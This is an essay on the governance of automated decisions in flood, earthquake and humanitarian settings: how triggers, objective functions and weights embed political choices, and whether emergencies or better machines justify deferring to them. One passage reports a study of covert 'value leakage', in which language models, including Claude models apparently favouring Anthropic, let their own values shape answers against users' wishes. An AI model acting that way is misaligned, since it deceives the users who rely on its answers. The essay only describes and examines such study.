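That morning's forecast was that the water at Rotterdam would reach 3.00 metres if the barrier stayed open. It reached only 2.44 metres, but the barrier was closed by then, so we can't tell from that reading whether the closure was necessary. The better evidence comes from Hook of Holland, on the seaward side, where the water rose to 3.13 metres, 3 centimetres above the forecast. Forecasts elsewhere were less accurate. At Delfzijl, in the north, the forecast was 58 centimetres too high. An error of that size at Rotterdam could close the port unnecessarily or, if the forecast were too low, leave the barrier open during a flood.

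One successful closure is weak evidence of reliability. A barrier that failed one time in nine would still have had an 89% chance of closing properly that night. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 consecutive successful closures, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. At one storm every 26 years, this would take about 78,000 years. A single storm also doesn't test the barrier against several in quick succession. Bakker and Rovers suggest in *Storm Surge Clusters, Multi-Peaked Storms and Their Effect on the Performance* that such clusters may matter as much as extreme water levels.

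Rijkswaterstaat therefore has to calculate the risk that the barrier will fail to close, and it uses the results to decide which parts to test, repair or replace. No official has to order the closure any more, but the barrier still depends on people who understand it. Bakker and colleagues point out that assessing the risk takes a great deal of knowledge about a unique machine that rarely runs, and that the agency struggles to attract and keep young technical staff.

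### Seconds: earthquakes

An earthquake leaves no time to ask anyone. It sends out P waves, which travel at roughly 6 kilometres a second and do little damage, and S waves, which travel at roughly 3.5 and shake the ground much harder. Sensors near the source detect the P waves. A computer estimates the earthquake's position and strength from the first few seconds of data, and a warning goes out electronically, much faster than either wave.

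Suppose detection and calculation take 8 seconds. The S waves reach a town 100 kilometres away after about 29 seconds, so it gets roughly 20 seconds' notice. A town 20 kilometres away feels them after 6 seconds and gets no notice. If a duty officer spent even half a minute checking the data first, neither town would get the warning in time.

Railways can use earthquake warnings to brake trains automatically, as Japan's high-speed lines do by cutting the power. A train at full speed can't stop within 20 seconds, but it can slow down, which reduces the damage if it derails. A false alarm usually delays passengers by a few minutes, so a railway can reasonably tolerate many of them, although the right number depends on how the disruption they cause compares with the losses that braking prevents.

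The effects of a public alert are less predictable because each person who receives it decides what to do. Some get under a table, while others may brake suddenly on a motorway or run outside, where falling glass could hit them. In December 2025 ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's early-warning system for the West Coast, warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. One false alarm is not enough to tell how often the system is wrong, and missing a real earthquake would have been worse. Any lasting damage will come from people ignoring the next alert. A seismologist might have caught the mistake, but in a real earthquake her check would have used up the warning time.

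### Days: money that follows a forecast

Forecast-based finance releases aid before a disaster. An aid organisation writes a plan before the season begins. If the forecast for a river or region passes a stated value, a fund pays a fixed sum for agreed actions, such as giving families cash or helping them move livestock. In the Red Cross and Red Crescent, the national society typically works out the trigger with the country's weather service, and the fund must approve the plan. The families at risk may have little say in it, although they know how high the water must rise before it causes them serious losses.

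Agencies usually have days to decide, and with drought they may have months, so they automate these decisions more to avoid politics than because time is short. Without a plan, an agency has to appeal for money, and donors tend to give only once they can see people suffering. A plan commits donors earlier, before they know which disaster will get the most attention.

The trials give some support for paying people before a disaster. In Bangladesh, families who received cash shortly before a flood were less likely to go without food than similar families who received none. The agencies did not choose the recipients at random, so existing differences between the families may explain part of the result. The trials are also better evidence for early cash than for automatic triggers, since a committee that met promptly could have sent the same money in time.

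The hard case is a disaster that the trigger misses. A plan might pay when a river is forecast to pass a certain height. If a village floods below that height because its embankment collapses, the villagers may lose as much as they would in a larger flood but get nothing from the plan. Insurers call this basis risk, the gap between what the contract measures and what people lose. Martini and colleagues (2022) left pandemics out of an assessment of food security, even though Covid-19 had recently shown how a pandemic can cut people off from food. A trigger built on such an assessment could miss hunger caused by a lockdown.

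An agency can keep a separate fund for these cases and let people decide when to use it. That would help the village but bring back the political judgement that the trigger was meant to remove. A humane scheme would be hard to run without some of that judgement.

### Conditions for letting the machine act

Missouri could go to court while the Army was still deciding whether to breach the levee. A ship's captain outside Rotterdam can't do that once BOS has started a closure, and neither can a passenger on a braking train. If people can't object at the moment of action, their protections must come before or after it. This implies five conditions: a narrow action, a public trigger, tested reliability, periodic review and a named owner.

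The action has to be narrow because people can't meaningfully agree in advance to something they can't foresee. The barrier meets this condition well because its gates can only close and open again, and in 2023 they were back in their docks within about eight and a half hours. Braking a train is just as simple. A public alert meets the condition less well because its effects depend on how the public reacts. A forecast-based payment is narrow as long as the plan fixes the sum and the purpose. Blowing up a levee would also be narrow but much more dangerous to automate, because nobody could quickly undo it.

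People who could lose from an automatic action need to know what triggers it while they can still contest it. Rijkswaterstaat publishes the barrier's closing levels, so the port can plan for them or press for a change. An earthquake alert can also have a published threshold, usually a magnitude and an expected strength of shaking. A public humanitarian plan may still mean little to a farmer if its trigger is a probability from a river model. Even the Dutch system can confuse people, because its forecasts assume an open barrier and the public hears a water level for Rotterdam that a successful closure will prevent. Zijderveld and colleagues raise the possibility of changing this practice.

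Reliability needs a target, and the right target depends on what happens when the machine fails. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) sets out how the Dutch derived one for barriers that have further dikes behind them:

P(barrier fails) ≤ P(max) / (10 × P(flood, if the barrier fails))

P(max) is the highest yearly chance of flooding that the law allows for the dikes behind the barrier. The factor of ten means that the barrier's failures may account for no more than a tenth of that chance. For example, if the law allowed one flood in 10,000 years and half of all barrier failures would lead to a flood, the barrier could fail at most once in 50,000 years. This formula covers a barrier that can no longer hold back the water. For storm surge barriers such as the Maeslant, the law separately limits the chance that they fail to close each time closure is necessary.

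The Maeslant barrier fell short of its target for years, which is a serious failing, but an inspection found the problem before a flood exposed it. Small earthquakes test a warning system often, but they don't fully test how it would handle large ones. A humanitarian trigger may not be reached for years, although its designers can apply it to old forecasts to see which past floods it would have caught.

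Review is necessary because facts and people's priorities change. The Dutch government reviews its flood-safety standards every twelve years. The 2026 evaluation found that the law sets no limit on a barrier's chance of failing to reopen, and recommended measurable requirements where this matters. In the 1990s, BOS's designers had already treated that failure as the more dangerous one, so the review works, but slowly. A humanitarian plan can change between seasons, and probably should, since people move and rivers change course. A false earthquake alert is a reason for an immediate review.

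A named owner has to answer for the result and be able to change the trigger. Rijkswaterstaat fills this role for the Maeslant barrier. According to the Rijkswaterstaat evaluation, barriers have their own standards partly to separate the barrier operator's duties from those of whoever runs the dikes behind it. With earthquake warnings, an agency issues the warning and the railway decides whether to brake. Accountability is weaker in forecast-based finance, where one body makes the forecast, another writes the plan and a third pays. If villagers get nothing, each body may blame the others.

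A system could meet all five conditions and still lack legitimacy. The conditions concern how to delegate a decision, and they assume that the people delegating it had the right to make it. If a commission with no legal authority over the farmland at Birds Point had published a trigger, tested the explosives and put its name to the plan, the farmers would still have been right to object.

### Why AI agents fit badly

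A general-purpose AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps. It may search files, write code or send messages. If an emergency service told an agent to keep a town safe from flooding, the agent would have to choose specific actions that nobody had agreed to in advance, which might include closing a road, alerting residents or redirecting pumps from the next town.

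The agency could give the agent a list of permitted actions. This would rule out some of the worst surprises if the agent kept to the list. But the agent would still choose among those actions at the time, and pre-authorisation is supposed to settle that choice beforehand.

Testing an agent is also much harder than testing a barrier. Even for a program that only moves a barrier's arms, Visscher had to leave out some situations. An agent that can use ordinary software and write its own has no comparable list of situations to check. When the developer replaces the model, the agency has tested only the old system, so a review every twelve years would be far too infrequent. Ownership is also unclear, because the agency chose the goal but the developer shaped how the agent pursues it.

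An agency could avoid most of these problems by connecting the agent to a single switch and letting it act only when a published measurement passes a fixed value, but a much simpler program could do that job.

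## Which political choices are made inside the calculation?

The Maeslant barrier's 3-metre trigger is a political choice as well as an engineering one, because it determines how often ships must wait so that Rotterdam stays dry. Programs that help governments plan contain many such choices, and most are harder to find. They can be in the formula, in the data, in where the map ends, or in the list of plans that the program compares. An invented example shows how much can depend on them.

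### One flood wall, three districts

A town can afford one flood wall, which would fully protect one of three districts. A flood destroys 30% of the value of the homes in a district and affects everyone who lives there.

| | District A | District B | District C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 500 | 900 | 130 |
| Value of each home | $800,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Residents | 1,200 | 2,700 | 400 |
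| Chance of a flood each year | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Expected damage per year | $1.2 million | $0.54 million | $0.29 million |
| Expected number of people flooded per year | 12 | 27 | 20 |

The last two rows follow from the others. Expected damage is the number of homes times the value per home, times the 30% that a flood destroys, times the chance of a flood. For A this is 500 × $800,000 × 0.3 × 0.01 = $1.2 million. The expected number of people flooded is the number of residents times the chance of a flood.

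If the town tells a program to prevent as much damage as possible, the program will put the wall in A. If the goal is to spare as many people as possible, the wall goes in B. If the goal is to protect the individuals in most danger, it goes in C, where each resident faces five times the risk of anyone in A or B.

The damage rule saves the town as a whole the most money, and the savings in A could in principle compensate the other districts, though this usually doesn't happen. Counting people makes sense because a flood disrupts life in a cheap house at least as much as in an expensive one. The rule that favours C fits the idea that nobody should have to live with far more danger than their neighbours. But if the town builds in C rather than B, an average of seven more people will be flooded each year.

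Better data could change which district wins under a given rule. No data can settle which rule is right.

Even if a council states no rule for weighing damage against the number of people flooded, it still weighs them when it chooses where to build. Building in A rather than B prevents an extra $660,000 of damage a year, but 15 more people are flooded each year. If the council chooses A and nothing else matters to it, it has decided that sparing one person a flood is worth less than $44,000. That may be a reasonable value, but the council should be aware that it is making this judgment.

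### The question and the objective

When the town asks which district should get the wall, it has already assumed that it should build one. It could have asked why it keeps approving new homes on the flood plain, or why its poorest families live in district C. Framing is this first choice of what the problem is.

Some researchers now use machine learning to forecast conflicts over water twelve months ahead. Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, worry that such forecasts label certain places as trouble spots and direct attention to the effects of a shortage rather than to who caused it. Vega (2026), in *Rethinking AI in the age of climate collapse*, makes the same complaint about presenting the whole climate crisis as something to optimise. An agency that buys a forecast can still ask who caused the shortage, but it will probably judge the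 forecast by the number of conflicts it helps avert and give nobody the job of investigating the cause.

Once the problem is defined, an optimisation program needs an objective function, the quantity to maximise or minimise. Louisiana, which is losing land to the sea, uses a program called the Planning Tool to help choose coastal projects. RAND's *Planning Tool Methods and Results* describes how the state has revised it for each new plan since 2012. Earlier plans measured flood damage in dollars. For the 2023 plan, after input from stakeholders and focus groups, the state's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA) added a measure that counts damaged buildings regardless of their value. CPRA (2023) calls this measure more equitable.

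Measuring prevented damage in dollars can rank places differently from measuring it in buildings. In *Nonstructural Risk Reduction Evaluation Results*, Wilson, Fischbach and colleagues (2023) estimated what Louisiana would gain by raising, floodproofing or buying out buildings at risk. In their projection for year 20, if every eligible owner took part, the programme would prevent $199 million of damage a year around Mandeville, where houses are expensive, and $132 million around Lafitte. But it would save the equivalent of more buildings around Lafitte (227) than around Mandeville (178). The two measures roughly agree in most communities, so the choice between them makes a large difference to only a few places.

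Counting buildings isn't neutral either, since a house with one occupant counts as much as a house with six. In the invented town, floods would reach an average of 5 homes a year in District A, 9 in B and 6.5 in C, so A would fall from first place to last.

### Weights, constraints and the discount rate

Agencies usually have several aims and often combine them by giving each a weight. Suppose the town scores each district on damage and on people by dividing its figure for each by the highest figure among the districts. A gets 1.00 for damage and 0.44 for people, while B gets 0.45 and 1.00. With equal weights, B wins by 0.725 to 0.722. If the town raises the weight on damage from 50% to 51%, A wins. Nobody can measure how much a town cares about damage to within one percentage point, so in a case this close, the person who enters the weights chooses the district.

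*Prioritizing the Components of Vulnerability in a Genetic Algorithms Minimization* (2015) describes a program that searches for ways to reduce flood risk. The researchers themselves rated seven components of vulnerability from 1 to 10 and turned the ratings into weights. Urbanisation got about 19% of the total and poverty 15%, compared with 12% and 19% in an earlier analysis. The paper reports both sets of weights and the results of running them through the same equations, so readers can compare the results, but neither set came from the people whose vulnerability it describes.

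A constraint is a condition that every plan must meet. The program rejects a plan that breaks it, however good the plan is otherwise. Panis (2025) lists what might constrain the choice of projects in Louisiana's next plan, including the budget, the size and type of projects, and the available sediment. Nature limits the sediment, but the legislature deliberately chose the budget of $50 billion over fifty years as an ambitious but attainable goal, according to *Louisiana Coastal Master Plan*, a page by the campaign coalition Restore the Mississippi River Delta. The state has also split its recent plans evenly between restoring land and protecting against floods. Although an even split looks impartial, it is still a decision about how much marsh to give up for flood safety.

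The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a calculation shrinks future costs and benefits. Preventing $100 of damage fifty years from now counts as about $22 today at a rate of 3.1%, and about $3 at 7%.

In the United States, the discount rate helps determine who gets money for flood protection. RAND explains that the law requires projects supported by FEMA's mitigation grants to be cost-effective, and FEMA's *Benefit-Cost Analysis* sets the test as benefits divided by costs of at least 1. In May 2024, the agency lowered the rate from 7% to 3.1% (FEMA, *Update to the Discount Rate Used in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, 2024). Smart Cities Dive reported that FEMA wanted to make grants easier to get, particularly for underserved communities. Less than a year later, on 8 April 2025, the White House budget director revoked the guidance behind the change and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought,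 *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). ASFPM's *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects* reports that the rate returned to 7%, including for projects still waiting for an award.

Suppose the town's wall costs $10 million and lasts fifty years. At a discount rate of 3.1%, the damage it prevents is worth about $30 million in A, $13.6 million in B and $7.4 million in C, so A and B both pass FEMA's test. For the same river and houses at 7%, the figures are $16.6 million, $7.5 million and $4 million, and only A passes.

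Economists disagree about how to set the discount rate. A descriptive approach bases it on the returns people earn on investments, because money spent on a wall could have been invested elsewhere. A prescriptive approach bases it on how much we ought to care about future generations. *Neglecting Uncertainties Biases House-Elevation Decisions to Manage Riverine Flood Risks* (2020), a study of raising houses above flood level, discusses the tension between the two. A high rate is defensible because a wall that earns less than other investments could leave future residents poorer, but this argument holds only if somebody actually invests the money for them.

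### Boundaries, missing data and missing options

After the Elbe flooded in 2002, the German state of Saxony strengthened its embankments. In the next severe flood, in 2013, Saxony's losses were about a seventh of those in 2002, while losses downstream in Saxony-Anhalt were about a tenth higher. In *Efficient or Fair?*, Ciullo, Kwakkel and colleagues (2020) think Saxony's better protection probably caused part of the damage downstream. The two floods were different, so the comparison is rough. But a calculation that covered only Saxony would have included the benefit of the embankments and left out any damage they caused downstream.

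Map boundaries can also affect who qualifies for help. Under the Biden administration, the Justice40 initiative aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities, which officials identified by census tract. *Equitably allocating wildfire resilience investments for power grids* (2024) explains that a tract qualified if it met a hardship threshold or lay within the borders of a federally recognised tribe. Indigenous people outside those borders could qualify only if their whole tract met a hardship threshold. *Beyond Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) adds that the choice of vulnerability index, and even how residents are matched to points on the power grid, can change where money for wildfire protection seems most needed.

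Averages over a large area can hide a badly exposed street. Louisiana's online map for the 2023 plan shows flood depths at roughly the scale of a city block but damage only for whole communities. CPRA (2025) has since offered project developers damage figures at the finer scale. The coarser scale was reasonable because, as Wilson and colleagues warn, uncertainty about individual buildings could bias finer-scale estimates. An agency may therefore have to choose between averages that hide the worst-exposed street and detailed figures that may be inaccurate.

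A program usually treats anything that nobody has recorded as zero. Louisiana's earlier plans left relatively mild tropical cyclones out of their simulated storms. The 2023 analysis included them, and the number of storms rose from 446 to 645. Until then, a place that flooded a little in every mild storm could have looked safer than it was. In Machen and Pearce's farming example, a program that optimises yields and carbon may push out inherited ways of working the land that support the wider ecosystem but are hard to measure. Ciullo and colleagues note that a cost-benefit analysis can include deaths only by putting a price on them. An analyst who leaves deaths out because pricing them is distasteful is in effect valuing them at zero.

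Finally, a program can choose only from the options it is given. Wilson and colleagues prepared twelve versions of Louisiana's building programme. In half of them, the state would offer to buy homes that needed more than 12 feet of protection, and in the other half the threshold was 14 feet. The team passed two versions on to the Planning Tool, both with the 14-foot threshold. As a result, none of the tool's 1,164 candidate projects would offer to buy the house of a family who needed 13 feet of protection instead of helping to raise it. The team had a defence, since this part of the plan set only an overall budget and didn't settle what would happen to any particular house. In the Rhine model that Ciullo and colleagues used, the Dutch side had 156 possible projects to give the river more room and the German side had none, so the program could raise embankments in Germany but couldn't widen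 the river there.

The same thing can happen without a computer. Machen and Pearce cite research on Britain's climate assemblies, in which members of the public debate policy. The research shows that a narrow range of options from the experts threatens the legitimacy of the result.

### Pareto-optimal sets

A program can assess plans on each aim separately instead of adding the aims together. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other available plan is better on one aim without being worse on another. The program throws out every plan that fails this test, and people choose from the rest. Nobody has to set weights beforehand, and the council can see what it would give up with each choice.

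If the town judges its three districts on damage and people, the Pareto-optimal set contains A and B. District C drops out because B beats it on both. If somebody adds individual risk as a third aim, C returns because it is the best on that aim. So whoever chose the aims decided whether the families in C would appear on the council's list. With the third aim, all three districts are in the set, so the method no longer narrows the choice. Every added aim makes it harder for one option to beat another on all of them, so a set based on everyone's concerns may be too large to help.

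Ciullo and colleagues applied several ethical principles to flood protection on the lower Rhine, where it crosses from Germany into the Netherlands. The measures available to their program were raising embankments, giving the river more room, and changing how much water flows down each branch. They posed the problem in four ways. The first minimised total cost in each country, meaning investment plus expected flood damage. The second did the same but barred any plan that increased the risk in any area. The third added the aim of reducing risk by the same amount of money everywhere, and the fourth the aim of reducing it by the same percentage.

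About half the plans that minimised cost alone raised flood risk in the IJssel valley, because doing so lowered the total cost. The ban on increasing risk prevented this, but it led to lower embankments in one German area to protect the valley downstream. Equal reductions in risk, measured in money, left the most endangered areas badly protected, and some of those plans cost more than doing nothing. Equal percentage reductions kept total damage close to that of the cheapest plans, with higher investment but a fairer spread of risk. Both of the last two aims were attempts at equality, so an official who asked only for "an equal plan" could have got either.

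The study also shows that the choice of axes can exclude aims again at a later stage. To make the final selection, Ciullo and colleagues kept plans that were Pareto-optimal on eight measures, all in euros: total cost in each of the two countries and expected damage in each of the six areas. This step could have removed a plan that cost more but saved more lives, and the people choosing from the final set would not have known about it.

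### Does optimisation hide politics?

Machen and Pearce argue that optimisation narrows a political debate before it begins. They say there is often no single best answer when people disagree about aims, and that a democratic decision gets its legitimacy from considering proposals that appeal to different groups. A program that delivers an optimum skips this step. Its weights are political choices, but the public can't debate them if they are hidden. Machen and Pearce point to Cognizant, a technology company that markets generative AI for every stage of advice, from framing the problem to recommending an answer. If an agency bought AI for all of these stages, elected officials would see only the options the software hadn't already ruled out.

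The article mostly warns of problems that could arise in climate policy, based on what has happened with AI elsewhere, and offers little evidence that they have already occurred. It is also too hard on Pareto-optimal plans, which it presents as a workaround for conflicting goals. This criticism is fair if an agency picks one plan from the set and calls it the optimum, but an agency that publishes the whole set tells its council that there is a choice to make.

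Machen and Pearce recommend four principles:

- Agencies should build AI for specific fields and treat it as one source of knowledge among many.
- Experts and the public should both debate its findings, and agencies should accept that opponents may have a legitimate alternative.
- The debate should extend to the inside of the system, including the values its designers built in.
- Agencies should respect knowledge that is hard to put into numbers.

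The invented town's council could follow these principles by publishing all three rankings, asking residents whether a fourth is missing, and listening to what the families in C say about living with a flood every twenty years or so. The principles don't include a way to decide after everyone has spoken, but a vote could fill that gap.

These principles are meant to prevent what the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls "values laundering", which means passing a contestable value judgement through a program so that it looks like a neutral technical result. He adds that officials have a motive to do this, because they can blame the machine for an unpopular choice they made. His main safeguard is for agencies to identify the weights, tolerated error rates and trade-offs in their systems and record how they set them. He also thinks AI can help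 with such decisions by setting out who wins and who loses under each option and leaving the choice to democratic institutions.

### When a written objective is better than a hidden one

The weights in human decisions are hidden too. A councillor who votes for the wall in A may want to prevent damage or may have friends there, and she may not be sure which reason moved her. Caputo acknowledges in a footnote that scholars have accused scientific advice of laundering values in much the same way. An objective function, by contrast, is written down, so a resident of C can read that it counts dollars, object, and ask for another run that counts people.

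Louisiana used to measure flood damage in dollars. After hearing from stakeholders, the state now evaluates flood-protection projects on both dollars and buildings, according to its Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA). Residents would probably struggle to win such a precise change if a committee weighed projects in private.

So the reply is good only under certain conditions. Outsiders need both the data and the formula to rerun the calculation. They also need to know about choices that the formula doesn't contain, such as the missing storms and the 14-foot threshold. Wilson and colleagues disclose both, though in a technical attachment that few people on the coast will open. Someone with the power to change the objective also has to listen early enough to act. Even then, a committee that argues in public has one advantage in that people can question its members about things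 that no formula covers.

The system must also use the written objective to produce its answer. An ordinary optimisation program does this, apart from bugs. A system that learns from past decisions does it less reliably, because it can pick up whatever weights officials used before, including some they would deny using.

The reply often fails for language models. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies cases in which a model's own values influence its answer against the user's stated or implied wishes. It calls the leakage covert if a user who took the model's statements at face value would think the answer was unbiased. One example is answers from Claude models that seem to favour Anthropic, their developer. If the town asked a chatbot to rank the districts by the number of people flooded, the council could read the instruction but couldn't see what else had shaped the ranking.

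The town could borrow the paper's method of asking the same question many times with one detail changed and comparing the answers. For example, it could swap the names of the districts and check whether each set of numbers keeps its rank. If the ranks change, something other than the numbers is affecting them. If they don't, the town has learned less, because, as *Value Leakage* points out, the model may have no preference between those particular options. It would be safer to have the language model help write the formula and ordinary software do the calculation, so that the council can check every weight.

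## Does an emergency, or a better machine, justify deferring to it?

A council facing a flood may have very little time to check every weight in a formula, and it may own a program with a better record than its staff. Both seem like reasons for deference, which means adopting a machine's answer because the machine gave it, without judging the reasons behind it. Deference differs from letting the Maeslant barrier close by itself, because people judged the barrier's trigger long before any storm, whereas an official who defers accepts an answer that nobody has judged.

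### The argument for deference

The case for deference has four premises:

1. Many lives depend on what the authority does next.
2. The machine predicts the effects of each action, or plans the response, better than the officials can.
3. Delay kills, so time spent checking the machine's answer costs lives.
4. The officials are exhausted and decide badly, so their checks would catch few mistakes.

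Therefore the officials should adopt the machine's answer without judging its reasons.

All four premises are sometimes true. Delay is especially harmful in an epidemic, because infections multiply. If they double every three and a half days, a government that waits a week faces four times as many infections.

But the conclusion follows only if the premises are true by a large enough margin. Suppose a program draws up evacuation plans, and 2% of them contain a mistake that would cost 200 lives. Officials could spend two hours checking each plan. They would catch half of the mistakes, but the delay would cost one life on average. Checking a plan then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 200 = 2 lives and costs 1, so the officials should check, even if they could never have written such good plans themselves. If only 0.5% of the plans contained such a mistake, checking would save half a life and cost 1, and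 they should defer. They should also defer at 2% if they are so tired that they catch only one mistake in ten, because checking would then save 0.4 lives. (People tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, so one in ten may not be far-fetched.)

### Facts and ends

That calculation assumed that everybody wanted to save as many lives as possible. An official who defers to the machine on facts accepts its prediction of what will happen, while one who defers on ends also lets it decide what to aim for and whose losses matter most.

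The second premise supports deferring to a machine on facts. People can learn to trust a program's forecasts by checking them against what happens. But a correct forecast does not settle what to do, as Birds Point showed. And the claim that a machine *plans* better already assumes a standard for judging plans.

The first premise shows that the decision matters, which is a reason to get both the facts and the goals right. Nearly everyone wants to save lives, but that agreement doesn't settle whose lives to put first when different actions would save different people.

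The risk of delay is a good reason to settle goals before an emergency. If nobody has done so, it is still a fairly weak reason to let the machine choose them, because choosing goals can take less time than working out the facts. A mayor can decide in a minute that the hospital comes before the industrial estate, but predicting which roads will still be dry at midnight takes much longer.

Exhaustion is a harder problem, because tired people judge goals badly too. But a rested deputy or a rule written in a calmer year would also solve it. Letting a program set the goals usually means accepting the judgement of whoever wrote its objective, who may have been rested but didn't have this town in mind.

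Someone who favors deferring to the machine could still answer that some aims really are better than others, and that a very capable machine might identify them more reliably than a mayor.

### Does knowing better give anyone the right to decide?

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher sets out an argument of this kind that the philosopher David Estlund examined as a threat to democracy. Suppose that some outcomes are right, that a way of governing is more legitimate the more reliably it reaches them, and that some people know better than others which outcomes those are. Government would then be more legitimate if those people held most of the power. Estlund calls this epistocracy. The same reasoning would put a machine in charge if a machine identified the right outcomes most reliably.

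According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring authority from expertise. An expert's knowledge is a reason to listen to her, but it doesn't by itself give her authority over anyone. The argument doesn't rely on doubts about the expert's knowledge, so it would also apply to a machine that was always right.

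Being better at a task doesn't give you the right to take it over. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives an example. Suppose you are excellent with money and your friend is hopeless. You would manage your friend's savings better, honestly and with the best intentions, but you still have no right to take over the account. The paper separates three questions about power, which it takes from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who holds it, how they use it, and what they use it for. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness are about how someone uses power, so they can't justify a particular person or company having it.

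The analogy with a friend who gambles away his savings has a serious weakness, because he mostly hurts himself, while an official who ignores a good forecast may let other people drown. Stone and Mittelstadt have a better example for emergencies, the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime had no right to rule, but preventing murder was so important that enforcing this law was justified anyway. Similarly, it could be right to follow an unauthorised machine if the alternative is a massacre or a flood. But a good result wouldn't give the machine authority, so an agency that relied on it in an emergency would have to get proper authority for it afterwards or stop using it.

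Another reply, which Rost attributes to the philosopher Joseph Raz, is that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People on a flood plain have reason to leave before the water arrives, so a reliable flood forecaster seems to have some authority over when they go. But Raz also requires that people can still judge the authority's performance for themselves. Residents can check a forecast by seeing whether the water came, but if a machine chooses which of two villages to flood, no later event shows which should have been spared. Raz's view therefore supports deferring to a machine about facts much better than it supports deferring to one about which ends to pursue.

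If knowledge doesn't give a right to decide, something else must, and Stone and Mittelstadt consider three candidates. Consent usually fails when the stakes are high, because people have no real alternative (a family can't choose another flood authority). Public reason, which they take from John Rawls, requires justifications that no reasonable person would reject. That may work for basic rights, but it is too general to settle questions such as how many false alarms are worth one extra correct warning. They find democratic authorisation most promising, in which every citizen has equal influence over who gets power and on what terms.

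Stone and Mittelstadt argue that requiring democratic authorisation doesn't have to leave technical questions to voters, who know little about flood models. A parliament authorises companies to sell insurance and sets limits on it, but doesn't work out each customer's premium. It could similarly authorise a forecasting system and say what an agency may use it for, while engineers choose the equations. An authority that already has a legal power needs new permission for a tool only if the tool changes that power or gives part of it to somebody new, such as a supplier whose software determines which districts count as being in danger.

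The insurance comparison is helpful, but it assumes that a parliament can separate the general terms from the technical details. Louisiana's 14-foot threshold for offering to buy a house looked like a technical detail, but it mattered a great deal to a family who needed 13 feet of protection and so didn't qualify for an offer.

### The threat of algocracy

Danaher's own worry is about what happens to everyone else when officials defer. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information and limit how people can take part. His argument is short:

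1. A legitimate way of making decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces how much they can do either.
3. So this reliance is a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. A traditional warehouse keeps books with books and lamps with lamps, so anyone can find things. Amazon instead let an algorithm put each item wherever there was space. This reduces waste and speeds up orders, but workers need the algorithm to find anything. They understand the system's purpose but can't follow what it does. Danaher fears that public decisions will change in the same way, one sensible improvement at a time, until nobody can take part without the machine's help.

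In his view, people must be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses, not just be told the general idea, such as that it picks out the households most at risk. He sees three obstacles: companies and governments keep their programs secret, systems that learn from data often can't explain their results, and each program depends on many others.

Danaher doesn't think human review solves the problem, because either the reviewers can't understand the system or only a few specialists can, and everyone else has to defer to them. He still thinks algorithms can catch tax cheats and make electricity grids more efficient, and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He therefore rejects simply dismantling them, but ends up rather pessimistic because he sees a real loss alongside these benefits.

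Danaher concedes that people already depend on experts they can't follow. Few residents could check the equations in an ordinary weather model. He replies that this dependence is a compromise we should escape if we can, but that doesn't show that a new forecasting program makes things much worse. People lose little by relying on a program for facts if they can compare its forecasts with the weather, but they lose more if it also chooses the goals, because their only check on those was hearing the reasons and arguing back. The warehouse example also makes the threat look slightly too large, because nobody has a political stake in where goods are shelved.

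Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, raises a different objection, arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads the government to violate people's rights and its own obligations to them. An algorithm apparently doesn't have such obligations, or not in the same sense as a human ruler, so critics need another ground for calling its rule illegitimate. This could be a problem for arguments about a future in which algorithms govern alone. It matters less for a river commission or a health ministry, because the people who run it still owe the public reasons for its decisions, whatever software they use.

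### Six threats and no single remedy

Stone and Mittelstadt ask who has the right to decide, and Danaher asks whether the public can follow the decision. Researchers in public administration list a broader set of problems. *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) identifies six threats to the input, throughput and output legitimacy of governments that use algorithms. An earlier overview, *De legitimiteit van het algoritmisch bestuur* (Meijer, Grimmelikhuijsen and Bovens, 2021), describes concerns ranging from discrimination to a weakened separation of powers.

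Deferring to a program during a single flood could harm all three kinds of legitimacy. The program might rank districts by an objective that no council debated, which is a failure of input. Officials who can't explain the ranking can't answer a resident's complaint, which is a failure of throughput. The program might also send rescue boats to the wrong district, which is a failure of output. Better software would make the last failure less likely, but not the first two.

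A defender of deference can fairly reply that committees also discriminate, hide their reasons and send boats to the wrong place. Such threats are reasons for safeguards, but they don't show that a person should always decide. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer would probably agree, since they recommend combining legal rules, civic participation and closer monitoring, and say there is "no silver bullet". But an agency has to build most of these safeguards, such as a complaints procedure, before the emergency, because it won't have time once the flood comes.

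### What would a time limit on a machine look like?

Democracies accept that emergencies justify unusual powers, but they usually require that the powers expire and that somebody later examines how the government used them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* recommends time limits and regular reports on the use of emergency powers so that Parliament can scrutinise them better. Similar conditions should apply if an emergency is the reason for deferring to a machine, because that reason no longer holds when the emergency ends.

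The simplest condition is an expiry date. An agency might let a program assign rescue boats without review for 72 hours, after which officials resume reviewing the reasons for its assignments unless an elected body renews the arrangement. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency overrides tend to become normal and expand. Renewal should therefore require a decision.

Expiry works less well for machines than for laws. A curfew ends when the law behind it lapses, but an agency that has relied on a program for a year may have moved the staff who used to do the work, and those who remain are out of practice. Danaher thinks it may be very difficult to insist on understandable systems once opaque ones dominate a field. An agency should therefore keep enough trained people to do the job without the program, and should sometimes have them do so. Rost adds that overriding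 a machine must not require abilities that the people in charge lack.

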